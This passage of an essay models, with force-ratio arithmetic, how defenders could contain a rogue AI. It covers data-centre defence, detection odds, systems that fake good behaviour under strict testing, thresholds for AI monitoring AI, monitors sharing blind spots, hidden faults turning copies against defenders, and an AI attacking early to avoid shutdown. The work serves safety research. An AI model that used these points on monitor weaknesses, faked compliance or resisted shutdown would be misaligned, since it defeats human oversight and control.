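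Dividing compute into three uses (rogue AI, defence and ordinary work) changes the ratio considerably. Suppose the world has 1,000 units of compute. Rogue AI uses 20 and obedient AI uses the other 980, a ratio of 49:1. But if 900 of the obedient AI's units are used to write advertisements and software, only 80 are left for defence, and the ratio falls to 4:1. Owners could move some of the 900 to defence in an emergency, much as NATO planned to call up reservists, if someone had arranged it beforehand.

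Barak's example of dominance is North Korea, which could have conquered much of the world 200 years ago with its present weapons but is now poor and isolated. In the LessWrong discussion of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, a commenter defending the argument says the balance should resemble that between the United States and North Korea, not that between the United States and Russia. The example is more encouraging for defenders who want to limit harm than for those who want to shut down every copy of an AI, because North Korea's government has survived decades of hostility from much stronger countries and built nuclear weapons in the meantime.

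### When both sides invest more

In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides spend more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which applies their work to computer security, reports that extra investment tends to help the attacker when total investment is low and the defender when it is high.

A simple model of software flaws shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and both sides search for them independently. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker can use any flaw that it finds and the defender misses. With search effort a, the attacker finds a given flaw with probability 1 − e^−a. With effort d, the defender misses it with probability e^−d. The expected number of usable flaws is

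100 × (1 − e^−a) × e^−d.

To keep this number at or below 0.1, which leaves roughly a 10 per cent chance that any usable flaw remains, the defender needs the following effort.

| Attacker's effort | Chance that the attacker finds a given flaw | Defender's effort needed | Defender : attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 4.6 | 46:1 |
| 1 | 63% | 6.4 | 6.4:1 |
| 3 | 95% | 6.9 | 2.3:1 |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 6.9 | 0.7:1 |

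The defender's effort hardly changes after the second row, because there are only 100 flaws to find. The required ratio falls from 46:1 to less than 1:1, so no single ratio describes what this defender needs. The calculation favours the defender by assuming that programmers add no new flaws and that every organisation installs the repairs. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes the related point that the defender's advantage depends on companies investing in defence.

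*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a cyber arms race in which greater investment could hurt the defender. In the model, an attacker's AI both strengthens attacks and wears down AI defences. The more a defender relies on AI, the more the attacker gains from learning to defeat it, so the defender's initial advantage can shrink as the defender spends more. For example, a company that replaced several kinds of check with one AI monitor would give attackers a good reason to study that monitor.

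The pattern also varies with the kind of attack. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military technologies, with missiles probably favouring the attacker. Biology may also favour the attacker. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that even a large advantage in compute might not help public institutions if designing and releasing a bioweapon is much easier than producing and distributing a vaccine. AI could design the vaccine quickly, but people would still have to fill the vials and give the injections.

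A required ratio can also be finite and still out of reach. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth in 1825. Stopping it would have taken finite resources, but more than anyone had at the time.

Defenders cannot always develop AI that is useful only for defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that tools for finding software flaws may also help attackers, and that developing AI for defence can shift the balance between attackers and defenders in ways that are hard to predict.

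### Thirty sites to defend

A government that wants to keep control of AI has to protect many places, as NATO did. Suppose it defends 30 data centres, and each one holds unless the attacker brings more than three times the strength defending it. By the arithmetic used for Central Europe, the defenders need 30 ÷ 3 = 10 times the attacker's strength if they cannot help one another, and one third of the attacker's strength if all the defenders can reach the attacked site in time.

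| Share of the other sites' defenders who arrive in time | Strength the defenders need, relative to the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 10% | 2.6 |
| 25% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.65 |
| All | 0.33 |

Reserves are valuable here too, and AI could make them faster. A security agent can start work at a threatened site within minutes if the site has spare hardware and its managers have already agreed to give the agent access. But someone has to notice the attack in time, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

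The number three in the calculation is a poor guide to computer networks, because it comes from land war and nobody has measured an equivalent for networks. If a site could hold only against an equal force, the range in the table would be 1 to 30.

An army that concentrates against one site has fewer troops left to attack the others, but a rogue AI that finds a flaw shared by all 30 sites can exploit it at every one with little extra effort. Using the same software everywhere therefore favours the attacker, unless the defenders find the flaw first. They can then repair every site just as easily.

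Losing even one site may be serious, so each site needs a very high chance of holding. If that chance is 99 per cent at every site, the chance that all 30 hold is only 74 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance of holding all 30, each site needs a 99.97 per cent chance.

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports a similar effect in 23 contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. The defenders repaired 54.3 per cent of the vulnerabilities, while the attackers gained initial access in 28.3 per cent of cases. When the defenders also had to keep their systems running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. *Certifying Ghosts* calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests are too few to show that the two sides were equal. The result fits the arithmetic better than it fits the view that AI gives either side an overwhelming advantage.

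### Skill against numbers

A rogue AI may be more capable than the AI systems people trust to fight it. Lanchester's equations give a rough estimate of how far greater numbers could make up for this. If each rogue copy is four times as effective as a trusted copy, the defenders need a 4:1 numerical advantage to match the rogue force when copies fight one-on-one, and 2:1 when every copy can act against the whole opposing force.

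Both figures assume that each weaker copy accomplishes something, which may not be true in some tasks. If a weak model has a 1 per cent chance of spotting a concealed program, a thousand independent attempts will almost certainly find it. But if the program relies on a trick the model cannot understand, every attempt will fail.

Writers who expect a very large gap in capability see little use in force ratios. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that an AI attack could succeed against the combined forces of the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares people trying to control a determined superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult, and concludes that the only chance would be to stop the AI before it becomes superintelligent.

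Others expect the gap to matter less. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion thinks people could win a war even against a rogue AI substantially more capable than they are, depending on which AI systems they could use. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that misalignment and a vast difference in strength do not guarantee catastrophe. An AI too strong for people to punish may still have to compete with rival AIs for what people produce, which would give it a reason to leave people able to produce it.

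Some evidence suggests that defensive work does not always need the best model. *Certifying Ghosts* describes a deployment in which a small model that an organisation could run on its own computers matched a leading model's defensive results and detected the attacker ten times faster in a complex scenario. But today's attackers use methods that a small model can recognise, so this result is weak evidence of how defenders would fare against an opponent far more capable than any of their models.

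### Finding the opponent

Like counterinsurgents, defenders hunting for an AI that hides on ordinary computers would get more from better detection than from more copies of their own AI systems that don't know where to look.

Barak considers detection more important than prevention for the most dangerous uses of AI. Someone who wants a model to answer a forbidden question needs to get past its refusals only once, but has to avoid detection with every question they ask. If each step of an attack independently has a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm, an attacker who needs 100 steps has about a 0.6 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed.

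An alarm helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff did not do so in June. The 5 per cent chances may also not be independent, because a method that gets past the monitor at the first step may get past it at every later step.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes shutting down parts of networks and denying a rogue AI compute, since an AI needs hardware to run. It warns that a strategically capable AI would be vulnerable only briefly, while it still depends on computers and networks that people can identify. The AI is therefore easiest to find early on, when the danger may still look too small to justify shutting anything down.

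### Strength that exists on paper

A count of obedient AI systems could be as misleading as the Afghan army's rolls, because a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere.

Lo and Zhao show how strict testing could make this worse. In one of their examples, serving people reduces an AI system's growth by 10 per cent, faking good behaviour reduces it by 15 per cent, and escaping human control reduces it by 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge one system in ten. People then cut the growth of every system they judge to be self-directed.

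| Cut in growth | Self-directed | Truly compliant | Fakes good behaviour | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Each number is a type's growth relative to that of a self-directed system without penalties, and the fastest growth in each row is in bold. When the penalty is small, selfish behaviour is still the best strategy. A very large penalty favours faking, because systems that really comply sometimes suffer it by mistake. Compliance is the best strategy only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. The costs are invented, but the example shows how people could record a rising number of obedient systems while the real number fell.

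Defensive AI may also be obedient but unavailable, like the commercial models whose safety filters blocked Hugging Face's requests after the July attack. Defenders can correct for this by testing in advance whether the systems they count on will do the work, though no such test existed for the loyalty of an Afghan garrison.

### Gradual gains and tipping points

Success rates in recorded battles and insurgencies do not clearly jump at a force ratio of 3:1 or at 20 counterinsurgents per 1,000 inhabitants. This is a reason to distrust any claim that a particular ratio would be safe in a contest with rogue AI, and to keep adding defences even below that ratio, since each addition may help.

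But an AI that replicates can produce a real threshold, where a small change in the share of machines cleared decides whether the AI spreads or dies out. If it adds a fraction g to its machines each week and the defenders then clear a fraction c of the total, its numbers shrink only when (1 + g) × (1 − c) is less than 1, which means c must exceed g ÷ (1 + g). If the AI grows by 20 per cent a week, the defenders must clear more than one machine in six each week. If it doubles every day, they must clear more than 99 per cent each week, which is equivalent to more than half each day.

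Using AI to monitor AI can produce another threshold. In Mohseni's model, monitors drawn from the AI population work only while misaligned variants stay below a tipping point. Suppose an AI gains 10 by breaking a rule and loses 25 if a monitor reports it. An honest monitor reports 80 per cent of violations, and a misaligned monitor reports none. If a share m of the monitors is misaligned, the expected loss is 25 × 0.8 × (1 − m), or 20 × (1 − m). The AI expects to gain from breaking the rule once m exceeds one half, so honest monitors must outnumber misaligned ones to deter it. If the gain is 18, the threshold for m falls to 10 per cent, and honest monitors must outnumber misaligned ones by more than 9:1.

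These numbers are invented, but thresholds of this kind have a plausible cause that the 3:1 rule lacks. Once variants benefit from breaking the rules, more of them do so, leaving fewer honest monitors to report them.

### Copies, switches and shared faults

An army needs months to train a soldier and several soldiers at home for each one deployed abroad. An AI developer can start a trained model on another machine in minutes, and the copies don't need leave. This favours whichever side has more spare hardware, which at first would normally be the defenders. But if defenders hold 99 units of compute and a rogue AI holds 1, the rogue AI could cut their advantage from 99:1 to about 8:1 (89.1 against 10.9) by hijacking a tenth of their machines, because the defenders lose each captured machine and the rogue AI gains it.

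The defenders can also switch machines off, which gives them a strong advantage while rogue AI runs on computers they control. That advantage shrinks if hospitals and power companies cannot do without the same systems.

An AI that expects to be switched off may also attack early. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that a model expecting replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the same danger on both sides, since people fear losing their advantage and the AI anticipates a shutdown. An early attack by a weak AI would be easier to defeat and would warn people about stronger AIs, which partly favours the defenders.

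*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that threats of punishment would restrain an uncontrolled AI at all. It recommends preparing dedicated teams and resources before an AI escapes human control. If deterrence fails, defenders lose one benefit NATO had from a strong force, the chance of preventing the war.

The difference from war that most favours the attacker is that the defenders may share a fault. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake at the same moment, which soldiers in one army rarely do, even if all of them are badly trained. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which deals with AI in finance, finds that monitors built on one underlying model share a blind spot, and that adding copies of the same monitor does not remove it.

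Even a partial overlap in the monitors' errors greatly reduces the benefit of adding more monitors. If the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of r, averaging the judgements of N monitors is as good as averaging N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 monitors are as good as 9.2 independent ones, and 10,000 are as good as just under 10. The defenders would gain more from a second model with different weaknesses than from 9,900 more copies of the first.

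A fault in a model's goals could be worse than a blind spot, because it could turn defenders into opponents. Suppose 90 units of obedient AI face 10 units of rogue AI, a ratio of 9:1. If 60 of the obedient units run on one model and a hidden fault makes them all change sides, 30 units face 70, a ratio of about 0.4:1. The Taliban gained from surrenders that spread from one Afghan garrison to the next, but copies of a model could change sides without learning that others had.

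Finally, a government can recover from losing a battle or even a province, but people might never get another attempt if rogue AI took lasting control of the systems they need to resist it. This favours the attacker, which can fail many times as long as people do not find and remove it. Defenders with a 99 per cent chance of defeating each serious attack have an 82 per cent chance of defeating 20 in a row, if the outcomes are independent and neither side improves between attacks. If their chance against each attack is 99.9 per cent, their chance of defeating all 20 is 98 per cent.

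In the battle records, attackers at 3:1 or better won about three quarters of the time. That may be good enough for a general who can attack again later, but people defending their control of AI would need a much higher chance of success. The records cannot show what ratio would provide it, because even at 6:1 or more, two of the 39 modern attacks did not succeed.
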